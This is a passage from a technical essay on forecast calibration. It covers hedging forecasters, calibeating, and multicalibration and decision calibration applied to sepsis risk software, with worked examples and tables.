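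Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves that such failures are typical in one mathematical sense. Two players build an endless weather record by taking turns adding a finite run of days. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated both on days with forecasts of at least 50% and on days with forecasts below 50%, and the second wants the forecaster to fail. On every turn, the second player makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 25 points. The first player can bring the errors back down each time but can't stop them from rising again, so they never settle at zero. Because the second player can always win, the set of records on which the forecaster is calibrated is "meagre", the topologists' term for a negligible set.

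Belot concludes that coherent forecasters are certain of success at a task in which failure is typical among the possibilities they consider. However, this sense of "typical" has little to do with what is likely to happen. The second player could instead add wet days until they made up 90% of the record, then on the next turn add dry days until they made up 90%, and so on. So the set of records in which the share of wet days settles at some value is also meagre, although a fair coin produces such a record with probability 1. Belot's theorem shows that every fixed method fails on some sequence, but it gives no reason to expect a forecaster in Denver to fail.

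### Why randomising helps

Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise. For example, the forecaster might say 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) defines the standard version of the game, in which the forecaster and the opponent choose simultaneously and then reveal their choices. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not which figure the forecaster will draw.

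The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a proof that a good method must exist, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) builds on its central idea. Suppose the opponent had to reveal the chance of rain each day before the forecaster spoke. The forecaster could repeat that chance, rounded to the nearest value on a fixed list, and over many days would be calibrated except for the rounding.

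No opponent would reveal the chance, but the forecaster does not need to know it. The game has finitely many moves, and whatever one player loses the other gains. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for such games: if a player who knows the opponent's plan can always keep the expected loss below some level, that player also has a single randomised plan that keeps it below that level against every plan the opponent might use. The theorem guarantees that a suitable plan exists without showing how to find one.

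Foster and Vohra's bound on the total calibration error over T days grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the bound on the average error per day shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). The forecaster needs eight times as many days to halve the bound on the average error. Later researchers have found methods that do slightly better.

### A simple method, worked by hand

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a method that needs only a notebook and a source of random numbers. For each permitted forecast x, the forecaster keeps a running gap,

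G(x) = (wet days that followed forecasts of x) − x × (number of forecasts of x).

A positive gap means it has rained too often after that forecast, and a negative gap means too rarely. If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses it. If none does, the forecaster finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and picks one at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. Such a pair always exists because the gap for 0% is never negative and the gap for 100% is never positive.

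In the invented game below, the forecaster may say only 0%, 50% or 100%, and draws each forecast at random. The opponent can work out the probability of each forecast but not which one will be drawn, and makes it rain whenever the average forecast, weighted by those probabilities, is below 50%.

| Day | Gaps at 0%, 50%, 100% | Possible forecasts | Drawn | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | Dry |
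| 2 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0% | 0% | Wet |
| 3 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 100% | 100% | Dry |
| 4 | 1, −0.5, −1 | 0% (chance 1/3) or 50% (2/3) | 50% | Wet |
| 5 | 1, 0, −1 | 50% | 50% | Dry |
| 6 | 1, −0.5, −1 | 0% (1/3) or 50% (2/3) | 0% | Wet |
| 7 | 2, −0.5, −1 | 0% (1/5) or 50% (4/5) | 50% | Wet |
| 8 | 2, 0, −1 | 50% | 50% | Dry |

The opponent wins the first three days, when the forecaster's choice is predictable. After that, the forecaster says 50% more and more often, and the opponent's rule makes wet and dry days roughly alternate. Each mistaken forecast of 0% makes the next one less likely. Over 1,000 days, the forecaster would say 0% about 22 times, always before rain, and 100% once, before a dry day. The forecast would be 50% on the other 977 or so days, half of which would be wet. The average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by how often each forecast is used, would be about 2.3 percentage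 points. It would be at least 50 points for any forecaster who doesn't randomise and faces an opponent who can work out each forecast.

To see why the method works, take the sum of the squared gaps, which is small when the forecaster is well calibrated. If the forecast is c and the outcome is y, the main part of the change in that sum is 2G(c)(y − c). On day 4, the expected value of G(c)(y − c) is

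- (1/3)(1)(1) + (2/3)(−0.5)(0.5) = 1/6 if it rains;
- (1/3)(1)(0) + (2/3)(−0.5)(−0.5) = 1/6 if it stays dry.

The opponent's choice makes no difference. The remaining 1/6 comes from the distance between the two possible forecasts, so it shrinks if the forecaster uses finer steps. With a slightly different version of the rule, Foster and Hart limit the long-run average error to at most half a step, which is 5 percentage points for a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% and half a point for one who rounds to the nearest 1%.

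Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is repairing an old record and makes no prediction about tomorrow. They suggest that how easy this is may help explain why many public forecasters of yes-or-no events are well calibrated, though they don't claim that any of these forecasters hedges deliberately.

The guarantee fails if the opponent sees the forecast before choosing. This matters when a forecast can affect the outcome, as a published chance of a bank run might by influencing depositors. For such cases, Foster and Hart weaken the test. Ordinary calibration puts forecasts of 69.9% and 70% in separate groups, while their "continuous" version lets each forecast count partly towards several neighbouring groups, in shares that change smoothly with the forecast. A forecaster can pass this version without randomising, even if the opponent hears every forecast in advance.

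### Good scores by bookkeeping

Hedging can pass many more tests than the usual calibration check. In *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) present a general method in which the game against nature "collapses into simple bookkeeping". Vovk, Takemura and Shafer developed the approach called "defensive forecasting" in 2005. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes it as choosing probabilities so that no continuous betting strategy can win unlimited money against the forecaster.

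The general method starts with a list of tests. Each test is a function f of the forecast pₜ and of any public information xₜ, and the forecaster tries to keep

(1/n) Σ f(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

close to zero for every function on the list. If f always equals 1, the test compares the average forecast with the overall share of events. If f equals 1 for forecasts of 30% and 0 otherwise, it checks the 30% group. A function that picks out one basketball player's free throws checks the forecasts for that player.

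The Brier score fits the same scheme. Compare the forecaster with a rival who says q every day. For any forecast p and outcome y,

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = −2(p − q)(y − p) − (p − q)².

If the forecaster keeps the average of (p − q)(y − p) near zero, the forecaster's Brier score will be at most slightly worse than the rival's. Two tests, with f = 1 and f = p, cover every constant q.

In *Calibrated Games* (2026), a post based on his lectures, Recht writes that he and Perdomo could reduce every measure of forecasting skill to some general form of calibration. He argues that someone who knows the scoring system in advance can do well at forecasting sports, weather or elections without knowing anything about them, and he warns that gaming the scoring system is not the same as being able to see the future.

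"Doing well" here means doing well compared with a chosen rival. Recht points out that nobody can guarantee a low Brier score against an opponent. In the 1,000-day game, the forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.267, and a rival who always said 50% would get 0.25. The shortfall of 0.017 would shrink as the game went on. But an observer who had noticed the weather alternating could have scored far better than either. The forecaster can match that observer only by adding the observer's rule to the list of tests, and someone who knows about weather has to suggest it.

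### Frequencies that never settle

Premise 2 of the critics' argument was that comparing forecasts with frequencies is meaningful only if a long-run frequency exists. The lengthening wet and dry spells described earlier, where the forecaster could be certain about every day, already counted against this premise. It also fails when each day's weather is uncertain. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 20% and 80%, starting at 20%, in blocks of one day, two days, four days, eight days and so on. A forecaster who knows the pattern states the correct chance every day.

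| Days so far | Forecasts of 20% | Forecasts of 80% | Average forecast | Expected share of wet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 341 | 682 | 60% | 60% |
| 2,047 | 1,365 | 682 | 40% | 40% |
| 4,095 | 1,365 | 2,730 | 60% | 60% |
| 8,191 | 5,461 | 2,730 | 40% | 40% |

The overall share of wet days swings between about 40% and 60% forever, but the forecasts remain calibrated. It rains on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast and about 80% of the others, and the average forecast rises and falls with the share of wet days.

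A second forecaster who states the share of wet days so far would do badly here. That share rises through 50% when the chance of rain is 80% and falls back through 50% when the chance is 20%. Each passage near 50% lasts about twice as long as the one before, so even among days with a forecast close to 50%, the share that are wet keeps swinging between about 40% and 60%.

In *One Probability, Two Roles*, Lu (2026) proves the general result that forecasts can equal the correct chance every day, given everything that has happened so far, while the share of days on which the event happens never settles. The proof uses blocks of 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 days, growing ever faster. A coin toss before each block decides whether all its days will be wet or all dry. The correct forecast of rain is 50% on the first day of a block and then 100% or 0% for the rest. By the end of the fourth block, the first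 three make up 0.8% of the record, so the share of wet days is close to either 0 or 1, depending on the fourth toss. Later tosses keep moving it between these extremes.

Lu also shows that knowing the probability of one particular long-run frequency isn't enough to determine the correct forecast. Suppose that one machine picks a fair coin half the time and otherwise a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. Another machine does the same, except that its biased coin lands heads only 10% of the time. Both have a 50% chance of producing a long-run frequency of exactly one half, but the correct forecast for heads on the first toss is 70% for the first machine and 30% for the second. A forecaster who knew all the possible frequencies and their probabilities could work out the correct forecast.

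Lu also works out how much stability calibration needs. The overall share of wet days settles if the average of the correct daily chances settles, which it doesn't in the doubling blocks. Calibration within a group chosen beforehand, such as all forecasts from 25% to 35%, requires that the forecasts equal the correct chances given the available information and that the forecaster keep making forecasts in that group indefinitely. It doesn't require the weather to be stable. But real forecasters can't confirm that their forecasts equal the correct chances, and they may stop using a group if they change their methods. Lu therefore recommends that anyone who calls a forecaster calibrated also state which groups they checked and what they assume will stay fixed.

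Foster and Vohra's forecaster hedges instead of relying on the correct chances. Steadier weather still makes the task easier. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) offers methods whose guarantees depend on how much the daily chances differ from a constant value.

A critic could narrow premise 2 to require a stable frequency only within each group of equal forecasts, and the doubling blocks would meet that requirement. But Foster and Hart point out that a calibrated forecaster creates those groups by dividing an arbitrary sequence into parts whose frequencies settle. The stability can come from how someone sorts the days and needn't exist in the weather beforehand. A tally of a finite record doesn't require stable frequencies even within the groups. Premise 2 is therefore false as a condition on the events, but the critics were right to suspect that we can learn little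 about them from calibration alone.

### What bookkeeping cannot supply

The usual reply to the ignorant forecaster is that their forecasts lack resolution. Höltgen observes that methods that use only the past record often repeat the average frequency. In the 1,000-day game, almost every forecast was 50%.

Resolution requires a pattern in the weather and someone who has noticed it. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where rain usually lasts exactly two days. The chance of rain there is 90% after a dry day and then a wet one, but 10% after a dry day and two wet ones. A forecaster who gives different probabilities in these two situations sorts the days into groups whose outcomes have a variance of only 0.09, compared with 0.25 in a group that is half wet and half dry. If each day were an independent toss of a fair coin, no method could bring the long-run Brier score below 0.25.

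A forecaster with this kind of knowledge may still be badly calibrated, and hedging on the record alone would discard that knowledge. Foster and Hart's solution is "calibeating", which replaces each of an expert's forecasts with the share of wet days among past days with the same forecast. In the long run, the resulting Brier score is at least as good as the expert's would have been with the calibration error removed. This guarantee holds for any weather and any expert who uses a limited number of different forecasts.

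Suppose an expert says 70% on ten days and it rains on the first, fourth, seventh and tenth. The calibeater has no record on the first day, so it copies the 70%. After that, it forecasts the share of earlier days on which it rained: 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 33%, 43%, 38% and 33%. Its early guesses are poor, and its Brier score over the ten days is 0.34, against the expert's 0.33. If it kept raining on 40% of days, the calibeater's score after 100 days would be about 0.26, while the expert's would still be 0.33. Correcting every forecast to 40% with hindsight would give 0.24.

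The calibeater knows no more about the weather than the hedger does, but gets a better score than the expert by using the expert's way of sorting days. So even a good Brier score is evidence only that somebody's knowledge went into the forecasts, and that person may not be the one who published them. An evaluator who wants to find the expert has to know whose forecasts each competitor could see.

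### Whether decisions are a harder test

Judging forecasts by the decisions people base on them may not expose an ignorant forecaster, depending on how the decisions are measured. One common measure is regret, or how much better a decision-maker would have done, in hindsight, with another fixed rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that when people act on forecasts as though they were correct, their regret over rules based on the stated forecast is exactly a calibration score. An ignorant forecaster who passes the calibration test can therefore pass this regret test too.

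An uninformed forecaster is less likely to pass a test that measures the losses themselves. Suppose wet and dry nights alternate, a forecaster always says 50%, and a roofer covers the roof whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 40%. The roofer covers it every night and wastes the cost on every dry one, for an average excess loss of 0.2 in units of the damage that rain would do. Leaving the roof open every night would bring an excess loss of 0.3. Because the forecast never changes, no rule based on it could do better than always covering, so the roofer's regret is zero. With a forecaster who knew the pattern, the excess loss would also be zero. Regret is the same in both cases because it compares only what people could have done with the forecasts they received.

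The full Brier score detects that difference, as total losses do. The hedger can pass tests of both calibration and regret, so choosing a decision-based standard doesn't by itself solve the problem. Total losses can also mislead, because weather that nobody could have predicted will make a good forecaster look bad.

Calibration is still useful to people who rely on forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company switched to a much more accurate model that was also calibrated, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra. If both models had been calibrated, the team could have kept using the forecasts in the same way after the switch.

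## One patient's risk of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some hospitals use software to forecast which patients will develop it. Suppose the software gives a patient, Alice, a 70% chance of sepsis in the next twelve hours. The hospital can check such forecasts against thousands of outcomes, as a weather service can. But no other patient has had exactly Alice's medical history and readings, so there is no rate of sepsis among identical patients to compare with her 70%. Tomorrow's weather is just as unrepeatable, but few people mind if rain forecasts are right only on average. Alice may mind a great deal if the same is true of her sepsis forecast, and her doctor, who has met her, may know something the software doesn't.

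### Which patients to count

In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although "the risk is different in the case of each woman". In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid suggests that the figure came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave people with a faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene "risks of up to 87%" by age 70. If so, Jolie's 87% was the top of a range for a large group. Someone who counted only BRCA1 carriers, or only those with a similar family history, could have given her a different number without learning anything new about her body.

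Dawid also imagines a student, Karl, who fails 10% of his exams and is about to take a statistics exam that 40% of students fail. Someone who knew only one of these figures could reasonably take it as Karl's risk of failing. Someone who knew both would want a single number that took account of Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but it is far from obvious how to calculate it.

Letting Karl retake the exam forever wouldn't necessarily reveal his risk either. Each failure might lower his confidence and make the next failure more likely, while each pass does the opposite. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. For each attempt, Karl draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. His risk of failing the first attempt is 50%, but his long-run share of failures is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0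 to 100%. That share depends partly on the result of the first attempt, so it doesn't measure how risky that attempt was.

Some researchers have tried to express how little we know about an individual case as a margin of error. If a card player wins unless the card is a diamond, the chance of winning is 75%, and the share of wins over 10,000 deals will probably be between 74% and 76%. The formula that gives this range for 10,000 deals gives a range of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid rejects this use of the formula because the share of wins in one deal can only be 0% or 100%. We are still uncertain about the card even though we know the chance of winning exactly.

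Dawid makes more progress by starting with individual forecasts and checking them against group frequencies. Suppose two forecasters know the same facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. We check each forecaster on every group that someone could pick out in advance using those facts. If both pass all the checks as the record grows without end, the difference between their forecasts for the same patient must shrink toward zero, even though no one has chosen a single reference class.

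However, this happens only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the figures for Alice and the next million patients and still pass. No method can guarantee passing every check, and forecasters who also had patients' blood test results would settle on different figures. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, though a good record gives us some reason to trust a forecaster's next figure. He also notes that using more detail about each person could make forecasts more informative but leaves fewer similar cases for checking them. For decisions such as parole, he thinks it may be worth restricting forecasters to a few characteristics.

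### How much a trusting doctor can lose

In *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference ICML, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) accept that nobody can verify a true probability for a patient like Alice. They ask what makes true probabilities useful and look for forecasts with the same properties. One of these properties is that people can safely act on the stated number.

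To measure how far forecasts fall short, they use the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and frequency that came to about 2.3 percentage points in the 1,000-day game:

ε = Σ Pr(p = v) × |E[y | p = v] − v|.

Here v stands for each stated probability in turn.

Now suppose a doctor has to choose an action a. Its utility is u(a, 1) if the patient develops sepsis and u(a, 0) otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chance of sepsis is p, the expected utility is

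u(a, p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

A trusting doctor treats the forecast as true and picks the action with the highest u(a, p). The theorem is that no other rule that uses only the forecast exceeds this doctor's average utility by more than 2ε.

For the proof, let q be the share of patients with forecast p who develop sepsis. For any action,

u(a, q) − u(a, p) = (q − p) × [u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)].

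The term in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. So if we calculate a rule's average utility from the forecasts instead of the outcomes, we will be wrong by at most the average size of q − p, which is ε. It follows that

actual utility of trusting
≥ calculated utility of trusting − ε
≥ calculated utility of the other rule − ε
≥ actual utility of the other rule − 2ε.

The second inequality holds because the trusting doctor picks the action with the highest calculated utility for each forecast. Collina and colleagues state the theorem for an assumed distribution of patients, but the same proof works for averages over a finished record, so the result doesn't require a long-run frequency of sepsis or a true probability for Alice.

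Suppose a doctor can give antibiotics now or wait. Treating has a utility of 0.8 if the patient develops sepsis and 0.9 if not, because unnecessary antibiotics do a little harm. Waiting has a utility of 0 if the patient develops sepsis and 1 if not. Treating has the higher expected utility when 0.9 − 0.1p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of sepsis, so the doctor is a threshold user who treats above about 11%. Here is an invented record for 1,000 patients.

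| Forecast | Patients | Developed sepsis | Trusting doctor | Total utility if all treated | Total utility if all wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 (5%) | Waits | 537.0 | 570.0 |
| 10% | 200 | 32 (16%) | Waits | 176.8 | 168.0 |
| 30% | 150 | 39 (26%) | Treats | 131.1 | 111.0 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 (70%) | Treats | 41.5 | 15.0 |

The forecasts are 6 points too low for a fifth of the patients and 4 points too high for 15% of them, so ε is 0.012 + 0.006 = 0.018. A doctor who trusts the forecasts gets an average utility of 0.9106. The best rule based on the forecasts would also treat the patients with a 10% forecast, for an average of 0.9194. Trusting the forecasts therefore lowers average utility by 0.0088 per patient, well within the limit of 0.036. The whole loss comes from the 10% group, where the error put the forecast on the wrong side of the doctor's threshold. The error in the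 30% group loses no utility, since treating is right at both 30% and 26%.

Gopalan and Hu give an example in which the loss reaches the full 2ε. Every patient has a forecast of 50%, but a share of 0.5 + ε develop the illness. The doctor scores 1 for guessing the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise. At 50% both guesses look equally good, so the doctor may always guess that the patient will stay well. That guess scores 0.5 − ε on average, while the opposite guess would have scored 0.5 + ε. The loss is much smaller if the forecasts are spread across the whole range and each is too high by ε. Few of them will then be close to any particular threshold, and even in the worst decision problem the loss is only about ε². An expected calibration error of 2 points therefore means a worst-case loss between about 0.0004 and 0.04.

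They also report the converse, that if trusting the forecasts is the best policy for every decision problem, the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated. So a hospital has a practical reason to want calibration if it doesn't know how its doctors will use the forecasts.

### When the doctor knows more

The theorem compares the trusting doctor only with rules that use the forecast alone. Suppose that half of the 200 patients with a 10% forecast had recently had surgery, and that 28 of these developed sepsis, compared with 4 of the others. A doctor who treated only the surgical patients would get a total utility of 183.2 across all 200, compared with 176.8 from treating everyone. Correcting the forecast from 10% to 16% would make it calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor tell the two kinds of patient apart.

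Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, wrote in November 2024 on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science* that claiming calibration is enough for good decisions can border on tautology. The claim assumes that the doctor has only the forecast to go on, but hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect them to notice things a model misses, including signs that its assumptions no longer hold. Hullman cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that a calibrated forecast may not be enough for someone with extra information to find the best policy.

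One answer is to require calibration within groups. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which starts with a list of groups, such as women, people over 70 and surgical patients. The groups may overlap. For each group g, we calculate the expected calibration error among its members and multiply it by the group's share of all patients. The forecasts are multicalibrated to within ε if

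Pr(g) × (expected calibration error within g) ≤ ε

for every group on the list. Collina and colleagues give the example of a ward where 80% of women and 20% of men develop sepsis, in equal numbers. A forecast of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated over the whole ward, but it is 30 points out for both sexes.

This changes the reference class problem, because a multicalibrated forecaster considering Venn's John Smith doesn't have to choose between Englishmen of fifty and consumptives. The forecasts must be right on average within both groups. They still needn't be right for Smith, and two forecasters who pass the same tests may give him different probabilities. The weighting by group size also protects small groups less. With ε at 0.01, forecasts for a group that makes up 2% of patients could be wrong by 50 percentage points and still pass.

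Longer lists bring back Venn's difficulty, since only perfect forecasts could pass if every patient formed a separate group. In a later post, Hullman doubts that hospitals often have enough data for a multicalibrated model, especially when there are many possible diagnoses, though theorists had told her that people could easily communicate uncertainty by using one. Some medical researchers she read dismiss calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as utopian and think ordinary calibration is enough. Others think checking particular groups is worthwhile because it may show where a model is going wrong.

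### An imaginary hospital

In 2021 Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona proposed a more general standard called outcome indistinguishability. It compares the real hospital with an imaginary one that has the same patients, where each patient develops sepsis with the probability the software gives. Collina and colleagues call this imaginary world Optimistica. An evaluator runs a list of tests on the outcomes, and the software passes if no test can distinguish the two hospitals.

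Each test is a function a(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, where x is what we know about the patient and p is the forecast. The software passes to within ε if

|E[a(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ ε

for every test on the list. These tests have the same form as those that a hedging forecaster can pass by bookkeeping. To measure the expected calibration error, we need functions that equal 1 at every forecast value that is too high and −1 at every value that is too low, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

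Long lists of simple tests are surprisingly cheap. To pass T tests to within ε, the number of patients the software must learn from grows in proportion to

log T / ε².

Going from 100 tests to a million only triples the number of patients needed. Multicalibration needs many more patients because it involves so many tests. If forecasts go up in steps of ε, there are about 1/ε possible values. We don't know in advance which will be too high and which too low, so each group needs a test for every possible pattern of highs and lows. With steps of 5 points, there are 21 values and about 2.1 million patterns. The number of patterns is roughly 2 to the power 1/ε, so its logarithm is proportional to 1/ε and the number of patients grows like 1/ε³. Collina and three colleagues proved in 2026 that no method can avoid this rate. With k possible outcomes instead of two, the rate becomes 1/ε^(k+1).

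### Testing only the recommendations

Doctors may not need all these tests. Software can forecast a patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results for the next day in enormous detail, but the doctor may only be choosing between antibiotics, surgery and no intervention. Decision calibration requires the forecasts to be unbiased over the cases where they lead to each action. For yes-or-no forecasts, the condition for action a is

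Σ p = Σ y, over the patients for whom a is the recommended action.

With three actions there are three tests.

This standard prevents swap regret, which is how much better a decision-maker would have done by replacing one action with another every time they took the first. If a doctor has no swap regret, each treatment, such as antibiotics or surgery, was the best choice on average for the patients who received it.

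The proof takes one step. Among the patients for whom the forecasts recommend antibiotics, the total utility of any action b is

u(b, 1) × Σ y + u(b, 0) × Σ (1 − y).

An action's total utility across these patients depends only on how many of them develop sepsis, and the forecasts add up to that number. So each action has the same total utility in the real hospital as in the imaginary one. Antibiotics are the best choice for each of these patients in the imaginary hospital, so they have the highest total utility there and therefore in the real one too. Höltgen's condition for the person with the umbrella also required the forecasts to add up correctly within the groups that a policy creates.

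The invented record fails this test. The forecasts for the 800 patients whose doctor waited add up to 50, but 62 developed sepsis. The forecasts for the 200 treated patients add up to 80, but 74 developed it. Even so, the doctor has no swap regret, because treating all of the 800 would have lowered their total utility from 738.0 to 713.8, and withholding treatment from all of the 200 would have lowered theirs from 172.6 to 126.0. Decision calibration is therefore sufficient but not necessary to prevent swap regret.

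Swap regret also does not detect some harmful mistakes. Suppose that only 18 of the 600 patients with a 5% forecast had developed sepsis. The forecasts for the waiting patients would still have added up to the correct total, 50, but waiting would have been wrong for the 200 patients with a 10% forecast. Swap regret does not detect this because it considers only changing the decision for all 800 at once. Foster and Hart use a stricter kind of regret, which allows a different replacement for each stated probability. By that measure, the doctor's regret would be 0.0088 per patient, which is the entire loss from trusting the forecasts.

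The table below compares how much data each standard needs. It omits constant factors, so the figures show how quickly the requirements grow but not how many patients a real hospital would need.

| Standard | Growth in patients needed | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone, using one constant forecast | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Decision calibration with 3 actions | log 3 / ε² | 440 | 11,000 |
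| Any 1,000 tests | log 1,000 / ε² | 2,800 | 69,000 |
| Multicalibration, yes-or-no outcome | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, 5 possible outcomes | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million | 1 trillion |

Decision calibration needs little data because someone has already specified the actions and their utilities. If another doctor worries more about antibiotic resistance and treats only when the predicted risk is above 20%, the hospital must run a new set of tests. Calibration covers both doctors, and any others, whatever they value. A hospital that knows exactly how it will use the forecasts can save a lot of data by judging them on those decisions, but the people who publish a forecast often can't know how it will be used.

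Hospitals can add either property to software they already have. Collina and colleagues sort patients by the old forecast, or by the action it recommends, and correct each group's forecasts separately. Sorting by forecast makes this a form of calibeating, which improves an expert's forecasts by correcting their calibration.

### Letting the doctor and the software confer

None of these standards uses what only the doctor knows. The doctor can't type an impression of how ill Alice looks into the software, and wouldn't be helped by seeing the thousands of numbers behind its forecast. Collina and colleagues suggest that the two exchange forecasts. In their illustration, the software starts at 10% and the doctor at 95%, and after a few more rounds both forecast 65%.

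The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two people with the same initial beliefs can't knowingly disagree if both reason perfectly. In 2004 Scott Aaronson showed that they can come close to agreeing after exchanging fairly few messages. But a doctor and a computer program don't share initial beliefs, and neither can do the calculations that perfect reasoning requires.

Calibration can replace both assumptions. Suppose that each forecast in the conversation is calibrated not only for its own value but for every combination of that value and the other party's previous forecast. If p′ is the previous forecast and p is the reply, then

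E(p′ − y)² − E(p − y)² = E(p′ − p)².

Each round lowers the Brier score by the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If the typical difference is 10 percentage points or more, the score falls by at least 0.01. The score can't fall below zero, so if the first forecast has a score of 0.25, there can be at most 25 such rounds.

The doctor and the software can agree without having combined their information. Suppose two warning signs each occur independently in half of patients, and sepsis develops if exactly one is present. The software's forecast uses one sign and the doctor's uses the other. Neither sign alone helps predict sepsis, so both forecasts are 50% and the two agree immediately, although both signs together would have predicted every case. Collina and colleagues show that a stricter kind of conversation does combine the information if, whenever the two sources together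 could improve on a constant forecast, at least one of them could do so alone. A doctor can't easily check whether this condition holds.

### Regret and calibration as two kinds of bet

Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, imagine a gambler who tries to prove a forecaster wrong by betting against each forecast. The gambler may make only bets that would not be profitable on average if the forecast were right. A calibration bet pays

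s(y − p),

where the stake s may be positive or negative. A regret bet names a rival forecast c and pays the amount by which the rival's loss is smaller. With squared error, that is

(y − p)² − (y − c)² = 2(c − p)(y − p) − (c − p)².

The first term on the right is a calibration bet with a stake of 2(c − p), and the second is a fee. As the rival gets closer to the original forecast, both terms shrink, but the fee shrinks much faster. The gambler can therefore choose a close rival, multiply the bet by a large number, and end up with almost exactly a calibration bet. For a forecast of 20%, a calibration bet with a stake of 1 wins 0.8 if the patient develops sepsis and loses 0.2 otherwise. A regret bet with a rival of 21%, multiplied by 50, wins 0.795 or loses 0.205.

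Derr and Williamson prove that this works for a wide class of forecasts and losses, including forecasts of averages. A gambler can prove the same forecasts wrong with either kind of bet, up to an arbitrarily small difference. The scores people use in practice are still not interchangeable, because the usual measures of regret don't let the gambler multiply the bets. Derr and Williamson arrange these measures by the kind of bet and what the gambler knows about the outcomes.

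| What the gambler knows | Regret bets | Calibration bets of limited size |
|---|---|---|
| The overall rate | Regret over the best constant forecast | Average bias |
| The rate after each stated probability | Swap regret, treating the forecast as the action | Calibration error |
| The rate after each stated probability in each group | Swap regret within groups | Multicalibration error |
| Every outcome | Total loss | Error for each individual |

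Critics who propose judging forecasts by total losses instead of calibration change both the row and the column. Total losses can expose an ignorant forecaster when regret and calibration can't, because of the change of row. The gambler in the bottom row already knows who will fall ill, and even a true probability of 70% looks bad to that gambler.

Foster and Hart connect calibration to decisions more directly. Any decision problem creates a proper scoring rule if we score each forecast by the result of the action it recommends. They prove that a forecasting method is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule if and only if everyone with bounded utilities has no regret, in the long run, from trusting it. Ordinary calibration guarantees this, because the calibration error under any bounded proper score is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the calibration error under the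 Brier score. If the Brier error shrinks to zero, so must the others. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know whether a doctor's threshold is 11% or 20%.

The theorem excludes the log score, whose penalties have no upper limit, and doesn't extend to calibeating. Foster and Hart give an example in which corrected forecasts do as well as they should under the Brier score but not under another bounded proper score. Doctors with different thresholds can therefore prefer different calibrated forecasters, as the users of the rain forecasts did.

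### Measuring the loss from a sample

A hospital has only a finite record for estimating how much its doctors could lose. The expected calibration error is a poor guide because tiny shifts in the forecasts can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu describe two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. If both get a forecast of 50%, the error is zero. If the first gets 49.9% and the second 50.1%, the error is 49.9 points.

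Measuring regret directly has the same problem. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the forecasts have enough decimal places, no two patients in a sample share the same one. With hindsight, someone could then replace each forecast with that patient's outcome and make no mistakes. Under squared error, the regret in the sample averages about 0.24, however many patients it includes, although the true regret is zero. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both put an upper limit on the regret of people who act on the exact forecast and reliably shrink to zero on samples of calibrated forecasts.

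Their solution is to change how people use the forecasts. Doctors round each one to a coarser scale, so that many patients share the same value, and act on the rounded figure. They round up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged, so that a tiny change in a forecast doesn't cause a jump in the score. The scale becomes finer as the measured error falls. With an error of 0.02, doctors would round to multiples of 1/64, and their swap regret in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1 would be at most 0.08.

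The sampling error of earlier measures with this guarantee shrank like 1/T^(1/3) for T patients, so halving it took eight times as many patients. The new measure's error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, so halving it takes only a little more than four times as many. In experiments, the new measure varied less from sample to sample than the alternatives in most settings. A rival measure, which allows only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order, stopped tracking swap regret when the forecasts had more complicated errors.

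### Answering for a single decision

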